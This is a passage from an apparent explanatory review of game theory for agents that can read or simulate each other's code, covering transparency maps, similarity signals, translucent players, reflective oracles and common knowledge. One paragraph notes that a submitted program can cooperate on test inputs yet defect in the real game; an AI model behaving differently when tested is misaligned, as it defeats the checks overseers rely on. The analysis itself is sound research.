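A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it submits and any belief that program receives, the player could switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

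If one program's action in an equilibrium were not a best response to the other's, its player could substitute a lookalike that takes the best response. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

This condition is sufficient for cooperation to fail, but not necessary. Suppose a map identifies CooperateBot exactly, but assigns probability 0.5 each to Careful and DefectBot whenever the opponent submits either one. If Careful's threshold is at most 0.5, two copies of it cooperate, but either player can switch to DefectBot unnoticed and get 5. If the threshold is higher, both copies defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore never an equilibrium, even though CooperateBot has no lookalike that defects.

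Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs can be exploited in the same way. A player can submit a program that cooperates on all the test inputs and defects on the input it receives in the real game. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the game.

### How transparency changed cooperation in experiments

The same paper measures the effect of transparency with eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that check how the opponent treats CooperateBot or DefectBot. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, which are 4, 3, 1 and 0 with 1 subtracted from each.

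The maps make similar programs hard to tell apart. A program at distance d from the true one gets a weight of e^(−d/T), and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With T = 1 and distances of 0, 1 and 2, for example, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising T makes the probabilities more equal. One family of maps measures distance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The second counts the changes needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, relative to the size of the larger tree.

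The paper compares the two families by their transparency level t, the share (from 0 to 1) of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a map removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a map with t = 0.48 removes 1.44 bits. The experiment finds all the equilibria for 101 levels of t and nine levels of caution, and reruns the earlier population simulations under these maps.

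At each of the six caution levels in the following table, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at some level of transparency and remains one at every higher level:

| Caution level α | Lowest t for full cooperation, behavioural maps | Lowest t for full cooperation, syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
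| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With behavioural maps and α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, every simulated population reaches full cooperation, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations end in mutual defection. The exceptions occur in three narrow ranges of t with behavioural maps, where populations cycle among four programs and both agents cooperate about a fifth of the time.

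These results assume that DupocBot fails to find a proof in the two pairings whose outcomes are still unknown. If it succeeds, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency. At the higher caution levels, full cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears between them.

### Is the belief a correct posterior?

In these models, the belief is only an input to the program. In the three-program example with w = 0.7, each opponent produces a different belief, so an agent that knew which belief each opponent produces could identify its opponent with certainty. This would also work at w = 0.34, and in the experiments at every transparency level above 0, where the true program always has the highest probability.

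The transparency level t doesn't capture this, because its formula treats the agent as receiving a single program's name, drawn at random from the belief, whereas the programs actually receive the whole belief. The thresholds in the table therefore show when programs that follow this rule can cooperate, not the minimum agents need to know to cooperate.

A noisy signal would be closer to ordinary uncertainty. Suppose each agent receives one name, which is the opponent's true program with probability 0.7 and each of the other two with probability 0.15. If all three programs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the named program a probability of 0.7, as before, but now an agent can mistake one program for another. Two copies of Careful each cooperate with probability 0.7, and each player expects 2.61 instead of 3. If one player switches to DefectBot, the other cooperates with probability 0.15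 and the switcher expects only 1.6, so the two copies are still an equilibrium.

The three programs are not equally common in this equilibrium, because both players submit Careful. A Bayesian agent that knew this would treat any other name as noise and always cooperate, so the opposing player could submit DefectBot and get 5. Cooperation survives only because Careful reacts to the signal as if it didn't know what the players submit. Careful's player has committed to this reaction, and the 0.7 is not what a fully informed agent would believe.

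### Seeing one noisy measure of similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees only a single, possibly noisy number that measures how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their programs came from the same code base.

The main example uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player chooses a threshold for its agent. Each agent then sees the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each agent from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the result is at most its own threshold.

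If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the noise is never above 1, so both agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. Now let the first player lower its threshold by d, where d is at most 1/2:

1. The distance between the thresholds becomes d.
2. The second agent cooperates if d plus its noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − d.
3. The first agent cooperates if d plus its noise is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d.
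4. With these payoffs, defecting always gains an agent 1, and the other agent's cooperation is always worth 3. The first player therefore expects 2d + 3(1 − d) = 3 − d.

If the first agent lowers its threshold further, its payoff falls even more. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the first agent already always cooperates and the greater distance makes the second agent cooperate less. A threshold of 1 for both agents is therefore an equilibrium, and so is any common threshold between 0 and 1. Thresholds of 0 or below give mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

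Full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting against a cooperator then gains 2 instead of 1. A player who lowers the threshold from 1 by d expects a payoff of 3 + d − 2d², which peaks at 3.125 when d = 1/4. The highest common threshold that neither player wants to change is 2/3. Each agent then cooperates two thirds of the time, and each player expects about 2.56.

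The amount of noise makes no difference in this example, because if the noise is ten times as large, the agents can choose thresholds ten times as high and get the same result. The shape of the noise distribution does matter. If the noise has no upper limit, no finite threshold guarantees cooperation. With normally distributed noise and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the common threshold can't be above the average noise, so each agent cooperates at most half the time.

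Faked readings do more damage than ordinary noise. In a variant of the example, each player tries to make the reading 0 and succeeds with probability m. With the original payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose agent always defects gets 1 + 3m by fooling the other agent. This exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation if m is above 2/3, so cooperation needs a signal that is credible at least a third of the time.

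The players also have to know how the signal is produced to work out what they would lose by changing a threshold. The agents need no beliefs, because they only compare a number with a threshold. In equilibrium, a Bayesian agent would know that the thresholds are equal and that any positive reading is noise, so it would learn nothing from the reading. As with Careful, cooperation depends on programs that respond to the signal anyway.

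### Which outcomes a similarity signal allows

A suitable signal can support the same outcomes as full access to source code. The proof uses a signal that is 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise. The programs play the desired strategies when the signal is 0 and punish each other when it is 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for example, one agent could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, giving them expected payoffs of 2 and 3.33 respectively.

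That signal doesn't really measure similarity, since it reads 0 for two programs that behave differently. More natural signals narrow the range of outcomes. A uniqueness theorem requires the following:

- The game is the same for both players, and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does.
- The signal treats the two players alike.
- No program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does.
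- A player can make its program look as different as possible from the opponent's while still playing any strategy it likes.

Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both of them. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's program. The theorem covers the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, but not 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the gain from defecting depends on the other agent's action.

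Small departures from these conditions can make the outcome unequal. Suppose two copies of an agent cooperate whenever the signal shows that they match, but the second wrongly sees a mismatch with probability 0.01 and then defects. The first agent's expected payoff is 2.97 and the second's is 3.01. The second does better despite being worse informed, and the first can't gain by punishing it.

### Learning to use similarity

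An equilibrium is of limited use if learning agents never find it, so the same paper tests whether neural networks find one in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each action is a function with ten inputs and three outputs, and its payoffs depend on how close it is to one function that represents cooperation and another that represents defection. Full mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and full mutual defection gives each −5. Each network also receives a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differ.

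The networks are adjusted in turn, each to do better against the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains nothing from cooperating with similar opponents unless its opponent already does the same, and neither network is likely to start doing so by chance.

In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to defect when it was large. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which is roughly consistent with the uniqueness theorem. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the first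 stage and lost part of that cooperation in the second. The result therefore shows that learning can preserve some similarity-based cooperation once earlier training has established it.

### Expecting a change of plan to be noticed

An agent may have no information about its opponent's code and still believe that its own plans are partly visible. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls such agents translucent players. A translucent player has one belief about what the others will do if it keeps to its plan and a separate belief for each action it might switch to, whereas an ordinary player evaluates every action with the same belief about the others.

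Suppose two players both plan to cooperate. Each thinks that if it switched to defection, the other would detect this with probability a and defect too. Switching then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a, compared with 3 for cooperating. Switching is better only if a is below 1/2.

A player who is less confident of the other's cooperation needs a higher chance of detection, a, to make cooperating worthwhile. If the other player would cooperate with probability b when it doesn't detect a defection, cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth 1 + 4b(1 − a). For b = 0.8, cooperating is better only if a is above 0.5625. If b is below 1/3, defecting is better even when detection is certain.

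When punishment is severe, a much smaller chance of detection is enough. Halpern and Pass describe two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued carries a large penalty p. Each firm discusses its decision with its board, and with probability ε the decision leaks and the other firm sues in response. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 20, neither firm wants to sue when ε is above 0.05.

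The leak causes the other player to change its action, so a causal reasoner can also accept the argument, which does not rely on treating one's own choice as evidence about a similar agent.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, emphasise that only the player's beliefs about the other's reaction matter, not what the other would actually do. They suggest that people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where nobody can detect a change of plan, because they carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often do notice. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs c and gives the other player a benefit B, and a player cooperates if abB is greater than c. This fits the observation that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is lower.

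The model therefore requires neither a credible signal nor common knowledge of where such a signal comes from. The belief is also not a posterior based on evidence. As long as both players cooperate, neither finds out whether the other would have noticed a defection.

Halpern and Pass also ask what happens if every player is rational, believes that the others would remain rational even if it switched its own action, and so on without end. They prove that an action is consistent with this assumption exactly when it survives repeated removal of "minimax dominated" actions. An action is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other action. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma survives because its best payoff is 3 and the worst payoff from defecting is 1. Strict dominance eliminates cooperation for ordinary players because it compares the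 two actions against the same opposing action.

This assumption also limits the punishments a translucent player expects to those that would be rational for the other player to carry out. In a program equilibrium, by contrast, a program can punish a deviation with any action, even one that hurts its own player.

### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* lets one player buy an exact prediction. In its main example, Alice can trust a company's program with her savings or walk out. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows, with Alice's first:

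| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the company's program is likely to defect, so Alice walks out and both get 0. Now suppose the company shares the code and Alice can pay 7 to run it in a sandbox. She then trusts the program only if it cooperates there.

The program can't always cooperate in equilibrium. If it did, Alice would save the 7 and trust it without checking, and the company would do better with a program that defects. Instead, both sides randomise:

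- Checking saves Alice 100 whenever the program would have defected. She is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly if the program defects with probability 0.07, because 0.07 × 100 = 7.
- A defecting program gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and 0 if she checks. The company is indifferent if Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6, because 150/6 = 25.

Alice therefore checks five times out of six. Her expected payoff is 16.25 and the company's is 25, so both do better than when she walks out. The old equilibrium, in which the program usually defects and Alice walks out without checking, also remains.

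Lowering the cost of simulation makes the program defect less often but doesn't make Alice check more often. At a cost of 2, the program's probability of defecting falls to 0.02, while Alice still checks with probability 5/6 because that keeps the company indifferent. At any cost above 20, simulation no longer helps, since the program would have to defect so often that Alice would rather walk out.

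Alice's beliefs are correct at every stage. Before checking, she gives defection its true probability of 0.07, and afterwards she knows the program's action. This requires that she tests the program the company actually uses, and that the program can't detect or respond to the test. Both players must also know that Alice can simulate and what it costs.

Being able to simulate can hurt the player who has the ability. In the following game, the first player chooses a row and the second a column:

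| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the second player, so the first player chooses Down and gets 2. If a small subsidy makes the first player always simulate, the second player can submit a program that plays Right. The first player's best reply is then Up, which lowers its payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the second player's from 1 to 2. Simulation turns the second player's choice into a commitment the first player can see. In other games, simulation harms both players, for example when the simulated player will cooperate only if it can keep its strategy private.

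### Simulating a program that flips coins

A program may use random bits that the simulator can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where simulation reveals only the probability of each action. This information is useless against a rock-paper-scissors program that chooses uniformly at random, whereas a simulator that could also predict the random bits would win every time.

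The change removes the benefit of simulation in the trust game. In this version, trusting a cooperative program gives both sides 20, and trusting a defecting one gives Alice −100 and the company 100. Simulation costs 2. If the program always cooperated, the company could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after checking. The company can keep lowering the probability to 100/120, or about 83%, where trusting is worth 0 to Alice. She has already paid for the simulation by then, so its cost doesn't affect her decision to trust. But checking then never earns back the 2 she spent, so she doesn't check, and the only equilibrium outcome is again that she walks out.

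Giving Alice a safer alternative restores the benefit. Suppose she can also trust the program partially, and the program can't tell how far she trusts it. Under partial trust, Alice and the company each get 10 if the program cooperates, while Alice gets −25 and the company gets 25 if it defects. If the probability of cooperation falls below 75/85, or about 88%, Alice switches from full to partial trust. This costs the company money, so it has a reason not to let the probability fall below that threshold.

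In the resulting equilibrium, the company submits the 88% program most of the time and a program that always defects about 8% of the time. Alice sometimes checks the program and otherwise trusts it partially. Her expected payoff is about 3.4, and the company's is about 17. The equilibrium depends on the program having no access to how far Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never helps when the simulated program observes the simulator's action before choosing its own.

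## Checking the result against common knowledge of rationality

Every model so far assumes that the agents share some knowledge or beliefs before they start to reason. In the trust game, for example, Alice can benefit from running the company's program only if both sides know that she can run it and what this costs her. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, where an agent is rational if its action maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. Under this assumption, each agent knows a lot about how the other reasons, but often nothing about what it will do.

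### Common knowledge and common belief

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. Common knowledge also requires that everyone know that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with diners who have barbecue sauce on their faces. Suppose two diners are messy, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face.

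Before the announcement, both messy diners knew that somebody was messy, but neither knew that the other knew it. After the announcement, neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and reached for a napkin at the first ring. So both reach for a napkin at the second ring. If there are k messy diners, they all do so at the kth ring.

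Let K(E) be the set of situations in which every agent knows E. E is common knowledge in the situations that belong to all of E, K(E), K(K(E)) and so on. An agent can know only what is true, but it can give probability 1 to something false, so game theorists often use common belief instead. They replace K(E) with B(E), the set of situations in which every agent gives E probability 1. If R is the event that every agent is rational, then rationality and common belief in rationality hold in the situations that belong to all of R, B(R), B(B(R)) and so on.

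### Which actions survive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory uses the following game to show what this assumption rules out:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

The second agent, who picks the column, always gets more from Left than from Right, so it never plays Right if it is rational. The first agent has reason to play Bottom only against Right, so it never plays Bottom if it is rational and believes that the second agent is too. Each successive removal of an option requires one more layer of belief. No further removal is possible after these two, because Top is best against Left, Middle is best against Centre, and each of the second agent's remaining options is also best against one of the first agent's.

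Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed in 1984 that the surviving actions, which they called rationalizable, are the ones rational players might choose. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1987) and Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang (1988) showed that if all agents are rational and commonly believe that they are, each plays a surviving action. Conversely, every game has a model of the agents' beliefs in which rationality and common belief in rationality allow all the surviving actions.

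In this game, the first agent may play Top because it expects Left, while the second may play Centre because it expects Middle. Each then gets 1 instead of 3, even though both are rational, each believes the other is rational, each believes the other believes this, and so on.

With three or more agents, the result depends on whether an agent may treat the others' choices as correlated. Suppose one agent chooses up or down, a second chooses left or right, and a third bets on their choices. Bet X pays 3 if the first chooses up, and bet Z pays 3 if the first chooses down. Bet Y pays 2 if they choose up and left or down and right. If the third agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of these two combinations, Y is worth 2 and the other bets are worth 1.5 each. But if it treats the choices as independent, Y is never best. If up has probability α, the better of X and Z is worth 3 max(α, 1 − α), while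 Y is worth at most 2 max(α, 1 − α).

Bernheim and Pearce excluded Y because they required independence, but the later theorem allows correlation, so Y remains. Agents with an ordinary reflective oracle would reject Y, as Bernheim and Pearce did, because the oracle answers separate calls independently.

### Why it excludes nothing in matching pennies

In matching pennies, the matcher can justify showing heads with a chain of beliefs:

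1. The matcher is certain that the mismatcher will show heads.
2. It thinks the mismatcher will do so because the mismatcher is certain that the matcher will show tails.
3. It thinks the mismatcher expects tails because it believes the matcher to be certain that the mismatcher will show tails.
4. It thinks the mismatcher attributes this belief to the matcher because the mismatcher would show tails if it were certain that the matcher would show heads.

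The chain has returned to the matcher showing heads, the action we wanted to justify, so it can repeat forever. Each action in it is a best response to the belief that supports it. Starting the chain at another point justifies tails for the matcher, or either side for the mismatcher, so common belief in rationality rules out neither action for either player.

If both agents hold definite beliefs from this chain, exactly one of them is wrong in every round. Each picks the side it expects to win with, so the mismatcher is wrong when the pennies match and the matcher is wrong when they differ. Both act optimally on their beliefs, so common belief in rationality meets the first requirement for stable beliefs. It fails the other two because the beliefs don't fit what happens and a single round refutes one of them.

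### What Nash equilibrium requires

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what would make the beliefs agree. They call an agent's probabilities for the others' actions its conjecture. With two agents, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the agents' payoffs, rationality and conjectures are all mutual knowledge. The proof is short:

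1. Suppose the first agent's conjecture gives some action of the second a positive probability.
2. The first agent knows the second's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the second is rational. The action must therefore be a best response to the second agent's conjecture.
3. The same holds with the agents exchanged, so each conjecture contains only best responses to the other. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

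Suppose the matcher thinks the mismatcher will show heads with probability 0.65. If the mismatcher knows this and knows that the matcher is rational, it is certain that the matcher will show heads, so it will show tails. But the matcher also knows the mismatcher's conjecture, so it should give tails probability 1, not 0.35. The two conjectures avoid this conflict only if each player thinks the other will show heads with probability 1/2.

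With three or more agents, two of them might disagree about a third. If one expects the third to show heads and the other expects tails, no single strategy of the third fits both conjectures, even if everyone knows what everyone expects. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore also require that the agents have a common prior, so that their beliefs differ only because they have different information, and that their conjectures be common knowledge. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge.

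Neither list of conditions includes common knowledge of rationality. Ben Polak pointed out in 1999 that the conditions for three or more agents imply it if the payoffs are common knowledge, as textbook games usually assume. The theorem can hold without it mainly in games where agents are unsure of one another's payoffs.

### What a shared oracle supplies

Each agent can get its conjectures, the correct probabilities of the others' actions, from a shared reflective oracle. Two agents get the same probabilities for a third agent's actions because they consult the same oracle. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so an agent multiplies its beliefs about individual agents to get its joint belief about several. The oracle therefore replaces the assumptions of a common prior and common knowledge of conjectures.

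The agents' rationality and payoffs come from their programs, not from the oracle. Each program contains its own payoffs and chooses whichever action the oracle reports as better. An agent's model of the world contains the other agents' programs, but no agent has to form the belief that another is rational. The oracle answers questions about a program that always shows heads just as accurately as questions about one that maximises its payoff.

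Aumann and Brandenburger assume that agents know one another's conjectures, while the oracle of Fallenstein and colleagues gives agents a way to learn them.

### Learners that do not assume rationality

Agents that learn from a suitable prior need even less knowledge of each other. Wyeth and colleagues correct an earlier claim by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein that all the players must know the others are Bayesian. Their convergence theorem requires every agent to act optimally on its beliefs, but no agent has to know that the others do. An agent also doesn't need to know the others' payoffs, because it doesn't assume that the others maximise them.

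Such an agent has no reason to begin with equilibrium play. Wyeth and colleagues note that if an opponent has usually chosen rock in similar games, a Bayesian might naturally choose paper instead of picking one of the three moves at random. The agents reach equilibrium later, as each learns how the others respond.

In the three-by-three game above, an agent that knows its opponent's payoffs and believes the opponent is rational can give Right zero probability before the first move. A learner starts by giving Right some probability and has to learn from experience whether its opponent plays it. But the learner can also learn to predict an opponent that does play Right, a move the other agent has ruled out.

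### Whether the oracle only moves the coordination problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge discusses Thomas Schelling's example of a couple, Robert and Liz, who lose each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, which depends on what she thinks he expects, and so on. A shared oracle that reports "second floor" to both would settle where they meet. So would a plan made at breakfast, and critics can object that the oracle is simply such a plan.

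Researchers who use these oracles largely accept the point. Meulemans and colleagues say that a shared oracle gives agents "precomputed consistency", because its answers come from a fixed point that somebody has already chosen. They leave methods for agents that meet without a shared oracle to future work.

Wyeth and colleagues also have doubts about the assumption, but they suggest a partial defence. A single agent can sensibly use one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. The surroundings don't have to use the oracle, as long as some program with access to it could produce the same behaviour. More speculatively, members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share something like an oracle. People also have limited computing power, so their reasoning about one another has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops.

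The appeal to culture works well for the department store, where Robert and Liz will meet at the coffee bar if both love coffee and know this about each other. It is less convincing when two companies' programs meet for the first time.

How much the objection matters depends on the game. In matching pennies, every reflective oracle makes both agents show heads half the time, so two agents with different oracles would still be right about each other, even if each wrongly assumed that they shared the same oracle. Common belief in rationality doesn't settle what the agents believe in this game. The oracle does, and it doesn't have to choose an equilibrium because there is only one. In a game where both agents win by showing the same side, the choice of equilibrium matters, because agents whose oracles settle on different sides never match.

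When agents learn in a repeated game, an opponent with a different oracle may use a strategy that no program can compute with the agent's own oracle. The agent's prior may then rule out what the opponent does, in which case the convergence theorem doesn't apply, even if the game has only one equilibrium.

A rule for choosing the oracle would help, but only if everyone used it. *Cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing by Pareto optimality, which doesn't distinguish heads-heads from tails-tails because each agent does equally well under both. Programs that search for proofs have a similar problem. Barasz and colleagues observe that such programs can turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but give no insight into how to solve it. They find it easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize.

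Standard game theory also relies on a shared assumption about which beliefs are possible. A model of the agents' beliefs lists the beliefs each agent might have, and the agents assume there are no others. In the three-by-three game, a model might allow only one belief for each agent, with the first certain of Left and the second certain of Top. Common belief in rationality then yields Top and Left, but only because the model excludes all other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory quotes the explanation that a "context" of history and convention rules out the other beliefs. This is similar to the defence of a shared oracle by appeal to culture.

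The modeller can't always avoid this by including every possible belief. Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler showed this in 2006 with a paradox that resembles the liar program. They use "assumption" to mean an agent's strongest belief, the one that implies all its others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Then Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong if and only if she doesn't believe it. They use the paradox to prove that no model contains an agent with every assumption that a standard logical language can describe. Models with probabilities are less restricted, and a universal one does exist.

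### Whose rationality counts when programs commit

A program such as DupocBot doesn't choose the action with the highest payoff, but the person who submits it may still be making the best choice. In a program equilibrium, common knowledge of rationality therefore has to mean common knowledge that the people who submit the programs are rational, not that the programs are rational when they act.

Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that, for a player who remembers all past moves, a plan is optimal exactly when each step is optimal as the player reaches it. This equivalence no longer holds when the opponent knows about the player's source code, because the opponent then responds to the plan itself.

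Common belief in the players' rationality barely restricts which programs they will submit. Take any program P that always halts. Let X be a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is exactly P, and defects otherwise. A player who expects to face X gets 3 or 5 by submitting P and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so P is the best response to X. X is in turn the best response to a program that cooperates only with X, and so on. So if the players may submit any program that always halts, repeated elimination removes none of them.

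In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, rationality alone rules out cooperation. Once programs can read each other, even CooperateBot is rationalizable, because a player might submit it hoping to meet a program that rewards it, but meet DefectBot instead. Program equilibrium excludes such mistakes by requiring each player to be right about what the other submits, which is again an assumption about conjectures.

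The following table compares what the models assume:

| Model | Rationality | Payoffs | Conjectures | Prior | Oracle | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common belief in rationality | Common belief | Common knowledge | May conflict | None | None | None |
| Aumann and Brandenburger, two agents | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge | May differ | None | None |
| Aumann and Brandenburger, three or more | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge | Common knowledge | Same | None | None |
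| Oracle agents, one round | True, but agents need not know it | Own, with the others' in their code | Correct, from the oracle | None | Same | Each other's code |
| Oracle learners, repeated game | True, but agents need not know it | Own only | Become accurate with play | May differ | Same | Same class |
| Reflective universal inductor | True, but agents need not know it | Own only | Become accurate with play | Same | Same | Same class |
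| Program equilibrium | Players only | Players know their own | Players expect the right programs | None | None | Same list, plus the transparency map if access is partial |

### Almost common knowledge

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that many levels of knowledge can have a very different effect from common knowledge. Two agents each choose A or B. In the usual state, they get 1 each if both choose A. In the other state, which has probability 0.1, they get 1 each if both choose B. An agent that chooses B alone loses 2 in either state, and all other payoffs are 0.

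Only the first agent sees the state. If the state is the rare one, the agents' computers automatically exchange messages: the first agent's computer sends a message, the second agent's computer confirms it, the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 0.01, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each agent sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. The computers send 100 messages on average, so both agents usually know the state, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

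Even so, if the first agent chooses A in the usual state, both choose A however many messages they have exchanged:

1. If the second agent has received nothing, the state is almost certainly the usual one, so it chooses A.
2. Suppose the first agent has sent one message and received no reply. Either its message failed, with probability 0.01, or the reply did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first possibility therefore has probability 0.5025, and in that case the second agent chooses A. Choosing B is worth at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 = −0.51, while A is worth 0, so the first agent chooses A.
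3. If the second agent has sent one reply and received no confirmation, it faces the same calculation, and so on for any number of messages.

Both agents therefore get 0 in the rare state. If the state were common knowledge, they could both choose B and get 1. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a person whose screen showed 17 messages would still choose A.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, proposed measuring how close agents are to common knowledge by how strong their beliefs are at every level, which is better than counting levels. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Monderer and Samet proved that an equilibrium of a game with commonly known payoffs remains an approximate equilibrium if the payoffs are very likely to be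 common p-belief, with p close to 1.

In the electronic mail game, an agent should choose B only if it believes the other agent will choose B with probability at least 2/3. But the rare state is never common p-belief for any p above 0.4975, because at some level of the agents' beliefs about each other, an agent always thinks it slightly more likely that its own last message was lost than that the reply was.

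Removing the confirmations solves the coordination problem, even though it leaves the agents with fewer levels of knowledge. Suppose the first computer sends one message and the second never replies. In the rare state, the first agent gives probability 0.99 to the message having arrived, and the second agent is certain of the state if it has. The rare state is then common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives. The agents can agree that in the rare state the first will choose B, and the second will choose B if it has the message. This gives the first agent an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97.

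The same problem can arise when agents send each other their source code over an unreliable network and confirm receipt. A shared oracle would not solve it, because the oracle makes beliefs about strategies consistent, while these agents are unsure which messages arrived.

### How many steps people take

People choose which programs to submit, so it matters how far they reason about one another. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Rosemarie Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to 2/3 of the average won a prize. That target can't be above 66.7, so higher guesses make no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4, and so on. Common knowledge of rationality therefore leads to 0.

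In the first round, the average guess was about 37, the median was 33, and nobody guessed 0. Many guesses were near 33, which is the best reply to an average of 50, or near 22, the best reply to an average of 33. Guesses fell towards 0 when the same group played again, which fits learning from experience better than a full chain of reasoning at the start.

A low guess would also have been a mistake in the first round, since the winning number was about 25. Someone who guessed 33 might have been able to reason much further but expected that others wouldn't. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the limits of people's own reasoning from their beliefs about how others reason.

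Terri Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used a design that depends less on assumptions about what people expect. Four players sit in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. The fourth player has one action that is best whatever the others do. Each person played two versions of the game in every position. The versions differed only in the fourth player's payoffs, which changed his best action. The third player should respond to this change if she believes that the fourth is rational. The second should respond only if she also believes that the third believes this, and the first only if she has one more level of belief.

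Kneeland estimated that 93% of the participants were rational, and that 71% were rational and believed that others were. The share fell to 44% with one more level of belief and to 22% with at least two more. At these rates, most people would avoid Right and Bottom in the three-by-three game above. More levels of belief would not help them in matching pennies, because no strategy can be eliminated.

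### Beliefs after a move that should not have happened

When agents move in turn, common knowledge of rationality runs into a further dispute. In a centipede game, Alan and Fiona take turns deciding whether to stop or continue, for up to four moves. Suppose the payoffs, with Alan's first, are as follows:

| Game ends | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Alan stops at move 1 | 1, 1 |
| Fiona stops at move 2 | 0, 3 |
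| Alan stops at move 3 | 2, 2 |
| Fiona stops at move 4 | 1, 4 |
| Nobody stops | 3, 3 |

At the last move, Fiona would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop. Alan foresees this and would stop at move 3, so Fiona would stop at move 2, and Alan therefore stops at move 1. This backward induction leaves both with 1, although both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge points out that longer games require the players to have more levels of knowledge about each other's rationality.

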